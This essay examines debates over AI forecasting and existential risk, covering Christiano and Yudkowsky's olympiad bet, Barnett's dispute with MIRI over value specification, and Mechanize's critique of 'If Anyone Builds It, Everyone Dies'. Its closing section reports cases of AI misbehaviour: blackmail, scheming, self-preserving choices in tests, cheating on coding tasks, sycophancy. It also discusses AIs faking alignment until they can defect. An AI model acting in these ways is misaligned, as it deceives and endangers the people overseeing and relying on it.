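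Cotra explained the difference using the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano thought AI had already had its first flight, with early successes such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Airplanes needed decades of investment before they changed travel, and he expected AI to follow a similar course. Yudkowsky thought the first flight was still to come. He expected that somebody would one day build the crucial system and it would work, and that studying earlier systems would do little to predict when.

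### Who owed the predictions

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had repeatedly surprised people who extrapolate trends, as Christiano does. Yudkowsky's examples were GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano thought this was nonsense, and that anyone with a better method should be able to beat him at predicting something measurable. He suggested betting on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the sizes of industries or the price of computing power. Yudkowsky could also pick any other quantity or yes-or-no question. "I'm willing to make a prediction about any old thing," Christiano wrote in his transcript with colleagues. In November he repeated the offer publicly, for any topic in AI, science or technology.

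Yudkowsky replied that he would mostly make the same short-term forecasts as Christiano. If asked whether computer chips would stay on trend for three more years, he would say yes, since he knew nothing special about them. Both men would consult superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, or copy their methods, which often means extending existing trends. Yudkowsky thought Christiano should be the one to make predictions because Christiano claimed to know more, namely that progress would be smooth and would get smoother as the field grew. Someone who believed this should be able to write down what the next five years will look like, and Yudkowsky could then point to the forecasts he found too confident. He also distrusted claims that an event had been on trend, because people can always find a suitable graph afterwards.

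AlphaGo illustrated the problem. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs had put the field about five years ahead of schedule, then reworked the figures and settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot more. Yudkowsky asked whether he had predicted AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol at the time. Christiano said he would search his old comments, and cited a research paper that he thought had made the win easy to foresee. Yudkowsky had not predicted the win himself. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, and he had not disagreed.

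Each man's request made sense, but Yudkowsky's could not have settled who was the better forecaster. If Christiano published twenty forecasts and two failed, nobody could tell whether Yudkowsky would have done better. To compare them, both had to give probabilities for the same events, and they could then learn something from small differences. Christiano gave an example in which Yudkowsky assigned a 20% chance to each of five surprising developments and Christiano assigned each 5%. If none of the five happened, the weight on Christiano's forecasts relative to Yudkowsky's would rise by a factor of (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happened, the relative weight on Yudkowsky's would rise by a factor of about 2.

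Christiano also saw an asymmetry in their accusations. He was saying only that Yudkowsky's arguments didn't convince him, while Yudkowsky was saying that Christiano's whole way of thinking fails when people apply it to the real world. If they agreed about every event before the end, no such event could show that one of them reasoned better. Christiano is right about this, regardless of who is right about AI. Later in the dialogue by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky softened his complaint, saying that when he tried to reason in Christiano's style, it seemed to fit the past badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another. Christiano also conceded in November that betting might not be worth their time, and that if so, he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

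### Cotra's basket of benchmarks

Yudkowsky said he could never have picked out Go in advance as the trend that would break, so he would need to bet on a portfolio of trends. Cotra designed such a bet. They would choose N benchmarks and plot how performance on each improved as models got larger. Yudkowsky would bet that performance would jump above the trend on more than K of them within two or three years, and Christiano would bet against it.

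A basket of benchmarks can turn a modest disagreement about each one into a large disagreement about the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are twenty benchmarks, and that Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking upward while Yudkowsky gives each 20%. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of three or more breaks should be about 8% for Christiano and 79% for Yudkowsky. Three or more breaks would then earn Yudkowsky more than three bits of credit, and fewer than three would earn Christiano about two. Real benchmarks are not independent, since one new method can lift many at once, so the actual gap would be smaller.

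In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky agreed with the idea in principle but expected it to fail in practice. He didn't know what would count as a break, and he expected both of them to base their probabilities on the same past data. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from roughly human to superhuman at a task, only for Christiano to adopt that trend as his own forecast. Cotra answered that Christiano would do something simpler and assume that a model ten times larger would perform as well as the existing curve implied.

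They could have solved both problems. They could have defined a break as, for example, a score that the curve predicted only for a model ten times the size. If they had looked at the data and come up with the same probabilities, they would have learned that they agreed about benchmarks.

Yudkowsky's other reason, which was harder to answer, was that he expected a measurable trend to continue, at least in the next instance, partly because developers tune their systems to do well on benchmarks. He thought the surprises would come in abilities that benchmarks miss, such as whether a system strikes people as intelligent. This view gave him little reason to take Cotra's bet, but he also can't count a broken benchmark trend as a success for it unless he gave that break a higher probability than Christiano did.

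### Signs of two different worlds

Since they couldn't agree on a bet, they looked for events that would suggest which of them was right. They nicknamed the two possibilities the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

| Event before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Whose view it supports | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a single AI project passes $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yudkowsky's view allows it too |
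| Spending on a single AI project reaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 | It has no deadline |
| Fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | It has no deadline |
| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and solar panels | Christiano's | It has no deadline |
| A new method matches the best translation systems with a tenth of the computing power | Yudkowsky's | Developers may not publish the comparison |
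| AI looks very capable but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky's | It is hard to measure |

Yudkowsky noticed that the signs without deadlines could prove Christiano right but never wrong. If no company had prepared a self-copying factory by a given year, Christiano could say that it was still too early.

Economic growth had a similar problem. While discussing their eventual olympiad forecast, Christiano offered a 25% probability that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to agree that automation was driving the growth, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win once the world seemed too close to ending for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay out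 just before the end of the world. Yudkowsky would presumably also win if AI stagnated until 2045, though that would hardly confirm his view. The threshold is also lower than the one in Christiano's essay, which was a doubling of output, since four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%.

The most useful disagreement in the September conversations was about how much progress a single discovery can bring. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky asked about transformers, the networks behind GPT-3. Christiano checked the paper that introduced them and found gains equivalent to about 100 times the computing power for translating English into German, and about 10 times for French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. He said that small teams making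 hundredfold improvements shortly before AI transformed the world would be very far from what he predicted. Resolving the disagreement would have mattered for takeoff because it was about what causes progress, but they didn't put probabilities on it.

Yudkowsky later suggested another sign, that a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, well before AI sped up the economy. Christiano put the chance at 1/3 that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky explained that he was mainly confident the growth would never come. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 65% if AI developed slowly, and 40% if the end was about five years away. On 24 September Christiano said a proof coming first wouldn't surprise him much after all, because 7% growth would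 come so late that there was plenty of time for one.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians had verified every step by the next day. The world economy had not come close to sustained growth of 7% a year. Christiano had given this outcome a probability of 1/3 and Yudkowsky between 40% and 65%, so it would be worth between a quarter of a bit and one bit to Yudkowsky. But they never agreed to score it, or decided whether a proof that a mathematician found with an AI counts as automated.

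### The olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students. They have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points apiece. In the November comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be at all surprised if AI made shocking progress on proving theorems in 2023 and won gold at the IMO in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

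Another commenter said the Metaculus forecast was about 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky laughed and said his own probability was at least 16%, but he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano then went through recent olympiads and realized contestants could often win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He raised his probability for a gold to 8% and kept his probability for solving the hardest problem at 4%.

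Christiano published the terms in February 2022. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set a rule, before anyone had seen the questions, for which problem would count as the "hardest". It would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was about geometry, or if problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 about algebra. The deadline was less clear, because both men had at some point said "end of 2025". On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecast, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the olympiad took place. They staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

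Taking the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or one bit. No gold by the deadline would earn Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bit. The scores are lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely, and Christiano would have needed seven or eight such wins to make up for one loss. Neither man was risking much of his reputation, since Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bit by his own probabilities and to lose about 0.04 by Christiano's.

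One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's relative weight was far too much for a question that neither he nor Christiano had studied carefully, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much and moved the rule to a footnote, though he still endorsed it in general. The objection is a good one, because Yudkowsky's 16% was simply double the Metaculus figure and not derived from his theory of AI. Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky on the forecast for different reasons, and thought most people working on deep learning would go above 16%. Someone could therefore predict the gold medal without expecting a sudden takeoff.

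### The gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved every problem except the sixth. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

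Some of the people involved were surprised. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* includes the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort. As a doctoral student in 2021, Wei had predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark much easier than the IMO, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true, which won Yudkowsky his bit of credit, and the prediction market resolved as "yes". Neither model solved Problem 6, which counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's rule because it was about combinatorics. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so nobody could score the two men against each other on it.

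In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the medals taught us little about what AI could do. It based this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The new models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models were allowed only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

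This is a sound argument about how much AI improved in the months before July 2025, but Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021 and 2022. Most of the surprise since then came before the medals. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), forecasters' median date for an AI gold was 2043 when asked in July 2021, but had moved to 2029 by July 2022 and to 2026 by July 2024. Someone who had followed the field closely could therefore learn little from the medals and still conclude that Christiano's 8% had been too low.

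The easy problems may have helped Yudkowsky win, but probably less than it seems, because they also helped the human contestants. That raised the score needed for gold to five complete solutions, up from four in some earlier years. Christiano had worried in advance about this kind of luck. He thought the hardest problem was a better test of whether machines could do what he doubted they could, and the machines did not solve it.

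### What the medals say about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He thought a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than slow, smooth scaling, would limit takeoff. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the four years from 2022 to 2025 without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

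The way the companies won gold offers some support for both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had taken a research idea few believed in and achieved a result fewer thought possible, which sounds like the kind of discovery Yudkowsky expects. But the team worked inside one of the best-funded AI companies, and Google reached the same score at the same olympiad with a somewhat different approach. This fits Christiano's expectation that no one gets far ahead of the rest in a crowded field.

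Even the full update, from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, would raise a person's p(doom) only from 29% to 35%. This uses the same illustrative figures as before, a 50% chance of catastrophe after a hard takeoff and 20% after a gradual one. The medals provide no evidence about those two figures, because a system can write correct proofs whether or not it has goals its developers did not intend. Christiano considers the danger of misalignment almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff. The earlier arrival of advanced AI might increase the danger by leaving less time to prepare, but that is a separate argument, which the forecast did not test.

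### The destination and the journey

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later cited these conversations as an example of how rarely people make bets about existential risk from AI. He praised Christiano's readiness to bet but thought the attempt had made almost no progress, and he called the olympiad forecast weak and unrelated to the real dispute. He wrote that Yudkowsky's view either made no near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones or made only general ones that were hard to bet on. He concluded that Yudkowsky's models of alignment do not constrain what Yudkowsky expects to see. For comparison, Turner recalled once giving up shard theory, an account of how training gives AI systems their values, as soon as an experiment seemed to contradict it, then returning to it when he found that he had read the data backwards.

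Rob Bensinger thought Turner's summary was unfair. He argued that an outcome can be much easier to predict than the path to it. People could use physics to predict that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky had never claimed to foresee how AI would change from month to month. He had offered to bet against a set of concrete predictions if Christiano would write them down, and had spent hours looking for something they could bet on.

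Turner wasn't persuaded. Under that offer, he wrote, Christiano would take all the risk while Yudkowsky judged him by a standard in his own head. Turner refused to give credit for trying, because people can easily look as if they are trying. This is a strong objection to the offer as Bensinger described it, but Yudkowsky could have met it by giving his own probability for each of Christiano's forecasts. Suppose Christiano says with 90% confidence that some quantity will fall within a certain range, and Yudkowsky, who thinks the future is less predictable, says 60%. If the quantity falls within the range, Christiano earns log₂(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.6 bit. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky earns log₂(0.4 / 0.1), or 2 bits. Yudkowsky wouldn't need to know what will happen instead, because "the journey is hard to predict" already implies that confident forecasters will be wrong more often than they expect.

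Bensinger is right that a theory can support a prediction about an outcome without describing the steps that lead to it. This works when many different paths lead to the same outcome. We can be sure that an ice cube left in a warm kitchen will be water by evening, even if we can't predict its shape in ten minutes. But we are sure because we have seen ice melt before. Likewise, the physics behind the Moon probe had passed many tests on falling objects and planets long before anyone built a suitable rocket.

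The catastrophe claim has no comparable record. For the speed of takeoff, Yudkowsky's main example in the dialogues was human evolution, which he and Christiano each took to support their own view of AI. Yudkowsky argued that if larger brains were enough for intelligence, dinosaurs or elephants should have developed it first, so our ancestors must have had better mental "algorithms" that made larger brains worth having. Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size, and pointed out that chimpanzees were already exceptionally smart.

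Predicting when doom will come makes it harder to avoid predicting what will happen before it. Cotra argued that if Yudkowsky expected doom so much sooner than Christiano did, the two should disagree about something before 2030. She took Yudkowsky to put the probability of doom by 2030 above 2/3, which Bensinger later said was a misunderstanding. Her argument works for any date Yudkowsky would accept, unless the decisive abilities appear only at the last moment.

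The clearest crux in the dialogues is whether AI systems will approach runaway growth gradually or cross a threshold. Christiano proposed measuring each AI system by how long it would need to improve itself to the point of runaway growth without human help. He guessed that this time was falling smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so slower systems would transform the world long before a two-hour one could exist. Yudkowsky expected a threshold. Systems below it would never reach runaway growth however long they ran, and the first system above it might need little time. If he is right, people tracking this measure might see almost no change until very late.

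A threshold of this kind is a coherent reason to expect a sudden end without dramatic early signs, and a long, steady fall in the time AI needs to improve itself would be evidence against it. But if Yudkowsky relies on it to explain why he can't make distinctive near-term predictions, he can't also use near-term events to show that his way of thinking works better than Christiano's. Christiano made this point in November 2021, when he wrote that his view of advanced AI was connected to his beliefs about ordinary progress. Ordinary progress could therefore count against his view, as the olympiad medals did.

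## Whether language models refuted a prediction about human values

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, tried to assess a prediction by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the SIAI). Unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast, the prediction had no deadline or probabilities. Barnett, who later co-wrote Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in his LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to give a machine a usable account of what people value.

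OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. It gave mostly sensible answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. Barnett thought this showed that one part of making AI safe was easier than MIRI had claimed, and that MIRI's researchers should say so. Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but had doubted that it would care about them.

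This dispute is more relevant to p(doom) than the olympiad medals are, because it concerns misalignment. But the supposed prediction is spread across about a decade of essays and papers, so the two sides also disagree about what it was.

### The mother in the burning building

Both sides refer to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, published on 24 November 2007. He asks you to imagine your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in. You have an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specify occurs. You can't give it instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and ask for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies your request. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

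You could keep adding conditions. You want her unhurt and would rather she were not traumatized. You would let the family dog die to save her, but you would prefer to keep the dog too. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because you can't tell in advance which of your values will matter when the device selects a way out.

If the pump were instead a robot that understood speech, you could tell it to fetch your mother. The dispute is about three abilities the robot might have.

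An AI might understand a person's values, in the sense that it can predict which outcomes would please or horrify them. But this alone doesn't protect the person, since a con artist also understands what the victim wants.

It might let you extract a usable statement of those values. You could describe any plan and get back a score, very low for the gas explosion and high for a firefighter leading her down the stairs. You could then use the scores to direct another machine. This works only if the robot knows the answer and gives it honestly.

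Or it might act on your values by using those scores to choose its own plan, even when nobody is watching. When people in the dispute ask whether an AI "cares", they mean whether its choices aim at your values in this way, not whether it has feelings.

Barnett's criticism of MIRI is about stating human values. He said several times that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone.

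### The texts behind the charge

MIRI's researchers used the term "value identification problem", or sometimes "value specification", for the task of stating human values in a form that a machine could use. Barnett's best evidence that they thought it was hard comes from Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky explained alignment in the mid-2010s. According to one entry, a good AI is hard to build because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". By the entry's reasoning, AIs don't automatically do the right thing, but building a good one wouldn't be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode.

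Soares similarly wrote in *The Value Learning Problem*, which Barnett cites in its 2016 version, that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at this. If you asked it whether blowing up the building was an acceptable way to get your mother out, it would answer no and explain why. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a later model about almost any outcome and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

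In reply to the objection that an ordinary person's judgment is too low a standard for a machine with enormous power, Barnett said that the older essays had not set a higher one. He is right about the parable of the Outcome Pump, since any bystander could have seen that the machine was making a mistake.

An even older argument shows why these texts are hard to interpret. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested building an AI motivated by human happiness, which it would recognize from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In a 2006 reply that appears in Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore thinks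 most laypeople would agree with Hibbard.

In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky responded to Hibbard's complaint by arguing that a machine trained on examples may learn a category that fits all of them but differs from the one its makers intended. In Hibbard's design, the part of the machine that recognizes happiness also supplies its goal, so a mistake in recognition is also a mistake in motivation. A writer in 2008 therefore had little reason to say which kind of mistake worried him. Language models separated the two, since a model can now describe a good rescue in detail while we remain unsure what goals guide its own choices.

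### The genie that knows

MIRI's replies have good support in the record. In September 2013 Bensinger published an essay about a genie that understands a wish perfectly but has no motive to grant it as intended. He was answering critics, including Loosemore, who argued that an AI too confused to understand "maximize human pleasure" would also be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence should understand our wishes, even better than we do. He was worried about the goals its makers would have given it much earlier, when neither they nor the machine understood human values well. The machine would later understand those values better, but it would have no reason to replace its original goals.

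Soares opens his paper with the same idea, warning that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. So the paper Barnett cites against MIRI also supports MIRI's account of what it believed.

In early 2024 Yudkowsky wrote that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the rescue, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that nothing in the story depends on a machine misjudging people. The essay is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before it can safely be given great power. He used 13,333 bits as an example and said that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem. He added that he hadn't claimed in the essay that supplying this information would be difficult,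 and that nothing in it rules out people typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. In May 2024 he put a shorter version of this reply at the top of the essay.

The essay's original audience makes his reading more plausible. A commenter who otherwise thought Yudkowsky dismissed his better critics too quickly recalled that people in those years really did propose to make AI safe with an elegant ethical system or by having it track smiling faces. A story about a device that follows requests literally is a good answer to those proposals.

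Soares replied that he only partly understood Barnett's argument. He too denied having said that it would be hard to get an AI to understand ethics, and he could see no other reason why GPT-4's ability to answer moral questions should matter. He thought choosing something worth optimizing for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the difficulty was in getting an AI to aim at whatever its makers chose.

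### Why a usable statement might help

Barnett thought these replies kept addressing a claim he had not made. One of his points was that language models not only understand instructions but also carry them out as people intend. Another LessWrong user had said the same of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, but admitted there were exceptions. For example, models had a strange tendency to write rhyming poems when asked for poems that don't rhyme, even though they may well have been able to tell the difference.

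His other point was about complexity. Yudkowsky had stressed that human values are complicated, presumably because this makes it harder to get an AI to care about them. But if a computer function could reliably score any outcome, an AI would only have to care about the function's output, and "the output of this function" is a short description, however complicated the function is inside.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can plug a function straight into an AI's goals, and that the function must take some physical form. If that form is a person pressing a button, an AI that wants the button pressed may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic because he thought that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that people could use simpler tools, without goals of their own, to help them check. By this stage they were arguing about how to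 supervise powerful AI, and Yudkowsky's 2007 essay could not settle that question.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky's position with an analogy from biology. Alice wants to grow meat in vats and needs cells with about 500 specific gene variants, which no cell will acquire by chance. Bob tells her that scientists have published a program that scores any genome for this purpose, so she can now define her target simply as whatever the program scores highest. Alice replies that this is useful to know, but she still has no way to put the variants into a cell. In the same way, having a function that scores rescues doesn't give us a way to build a robot that wants to carry out the best one.

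Someone else objected that this was true when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but that there are now several plausible plans for using what an AI knows to shape what it does. Developers already train models partly on other models' ratings of their answers. So Alice's laboratory has some tools, though it is unclear how well they would work on a system far more capable than the people using them.

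As one commenter pointed out, the complexity of human values makes a practical difference only if developers have partial control over an AI's goals, enough to instill a simple goal but not a complicated one. If they had no control and the right goals took 100 bits to specify, the chance of hitting them by luck would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so it would hardly matter if human values took 13,333 bits instead. With partial control, a short way of referring to human values could help substantially. Yudkowsky can consistently say that developers have almost no control, but then the complexity of human values was never an important reason for pessimism.

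### How far the texts settle it

None of these texts predicts that a superintelligence will be unable to tell a rescue from an explosion, and Bensinger's essay said the opposite ten years before Barnett's post. The crude version of the charge against MIRI, which treats the burning building as a failed prediction of that kind, is therefore wrong.

Barnett's narrower charge holds up better. The Arbital entry and Soares's paper both treat stating human values as a serious difficulty of its own, separate from whether an AI would care about them. Bensinger's 2013 essay also supports Barnett, although people usually cite it against him. Bensinger wrote that getting the "seed", an early AI that would later improve itself into a superintelligence, to fully understand an instruction like "Be Friendly!" looked at least as hard as programming friendliness into it directly, and that an AI's competence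 with language "isn't easy or solved". Language models acquired most of that competence by learning to predict ordinary text, without anyone first having to work out a theory of meaning. The essay therefore looks too pessimistic about the seed, though it is right about the "genie", the later superintelligence.

The replies' main omission is the order of events. Yudkowsky wrote "OBVIOUSLY yes" about a superintelligence, which leaves open what he expected from weaker systems. One person responding to his 2024 comment described the old worry as a trap. An AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI capable of understanding them would already be capable of killing us. Understanding then arrived in systems that people could still switch off and retrain, so developers can now use that understanding as a target for training. The same person still saw significant risk,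 since training might produce an AI that only pretends to share our values.

Barnett's evidence also has limits. A skeptical commenter said he wouldn't want any existing model to be the final judge of outcomes, because people can trick models into ignoring their training and because models make things up. A more basic problem is that a scoring function can be right about almost every plan a person would think of and still be badly wrong about a few strange ones. A powerful optimizer searches for the highest score, even when that score is a mistake, which is how the Outcome Pump arrived at the gas main explosion. GPT-4's good answers to everyday questions show that a large part of human morality can be put into a usable form, but not that the result would remain reliable under that kind of search. Barnett himself claimed only that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution.

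How much the evidence should lower someone's estimate of the danger depends on why that estimate was high. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that we would fail to specify human values, and a 60% chance that we would fail to make an AI pursue them even with a good specification. The chance of succeeding at both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so their probability of misalignment is 80%. If they cut the first figure from 50% to 10% because of GPT-4, the total falls to 64%. Someone who began with 10% and 90% had a total of 91%, and cutting the 10% to 2% lowers it only to about 90%.

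Soares's "less than a fifth" places him near the second person, but he wrote it after GPT-4 came out. None of the older texts gives the share of the problem that MIRI attributed to specification. The Arbital entry suggests it was large, while Bensinger's genie suggests it was small. A reader can't tell whether MIRI's researchers held the same view all along or began to emphasize a different part of it after seeing the evidence. The researchers may not be able to tell either, because what people learn later affects how they remember their old opinions.

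Yudkowsky and Soares's current case rests mainly on what AIs will pursue. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes the worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in his own piece, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. They expect training to give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that lead to good behavior during training but to disaster once the AIs are more powerful or face unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously but is less worried than they are, especially about AIs of intermediate ability. A model's skill at answering moral questions is weak evidence against such a theory, because an AI could have that skill along with almost any set of drives.

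### Predictions reconstructed from prose

Garfinkel could check Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction about nanotechnology against the date it gave. Barnett had to assemble a prediction from an encyclopedia entry, a technical paper and a story about a time machine, and then ask whether GPT-4 contradicted it. Yudkowsky accused him of anachronism for saying the 2007 essay was about "outer alignment", a term someone else coined years later. Barnett replied that he was only using the term as a label for a problem the essay plainly describes, and that he could respond to what Yudkowsky had written but not to his unwritten thoughts. Both complaints are reasonable. Anyone testing a theory against events described in a different vocabulary must first translate it, and they do so already knowing how the events turned out.

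Someone could have prevented most of this dispute by asking a specific question in 2016, for example whether an AI would agree with most people on at least 95% of everyday moral questions before any AI could outwit its developers. If the two sides had given different probabilities, one of them could since have earned credit. If they had given the same probability, the argument over GPT-4 would have been pointless. Nobody asked, so neither side has earned credit, and advocates on both sides can still choose the quotations that suit them.

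Barnett did try to get commitments about the future. Responding to Yudkowsky in 2024, he granted that the theory might have been about systems far beyond GPT-4 all along, in which case GPT-4 would not refute it. He then asked whether either of two observations would contradict it. In one, a model about as capable as a top human at long computer-based tasks can pursue goals for months, generally follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down or modify it. In the other, AI has automated much of the economy, including scientific research, and shops sell strawberries that are identical down to their cells, but humanity is still alive. Yudkowsky has used making such strawberries as an example of a task we don't know how to make a powerful AI do safely.

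These questions are better than any about what the 2007 essay meant, because people can answer them before they know the outcome. A pessimist would struggle to explain away the strawberries. The obedient model is a weaker test, because an AI might play along with its training until it has a good opportunity to defect. A participant in the later discussion under the essay noted that such an AI would rescue your mother exactly as you wished for as long as you had power over it.

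## The charge that misalignment theory cannot be tested

Two years after his dispute with MIRI over human values, Barnett returned to the problem of an AI that behaves well only while people have power over it. By then he had founded the start-up Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. On 25 November 2025 the three published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They knew of no text that everyone worried about AI accepts, but thought the book came closest.

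Mechanize hopes to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy, so its founders stand to gain if fewer people fear AI. When a reader raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum, another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000 from donations by people who fear AI.

### The book's evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs built with current methods to acquire preferences very unlike ours and, once more powerful than we are, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, since an observer of early life could hardly have predicted that natural selection would produce peacocks with enormous tails or people who enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict" in the same way, whatever its developers intend.

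Mechanize's founders agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they think the thesis should have consequences for existing AIs, because it is about training methods that companies already use. They found almost no research on real systems in the chapter that makes the main argument. The chapter contains a conversation of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about "Mink", the AI of an imaginary company. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence.

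The book's online appendix has more evidence. It lists six kinds of bad behavior by real systems:

- In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
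- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that they contradict the idea that developers can easily make AIs nice. Mechanize's founders reply that every case shows a recognizably human failing, noting that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better, and add that such behavior is as rare among chatbots as among people.

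Neither theory predicts much. People have done almost anything a chatbot might do, so "human drives" rules out very little. "Alien drives" also rules out little, because language models learn from human writing and would probably pursue even a strange goal in a familiar way. A critic of the essay proposed some cases with no obvious human precedent. GPT-4o sometimes took on a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, and Claude models talking to each other drifted into what people called "spiritual bliss". These fixations are odd, but they are only weak evidence that a more powerful system would kill anyone.

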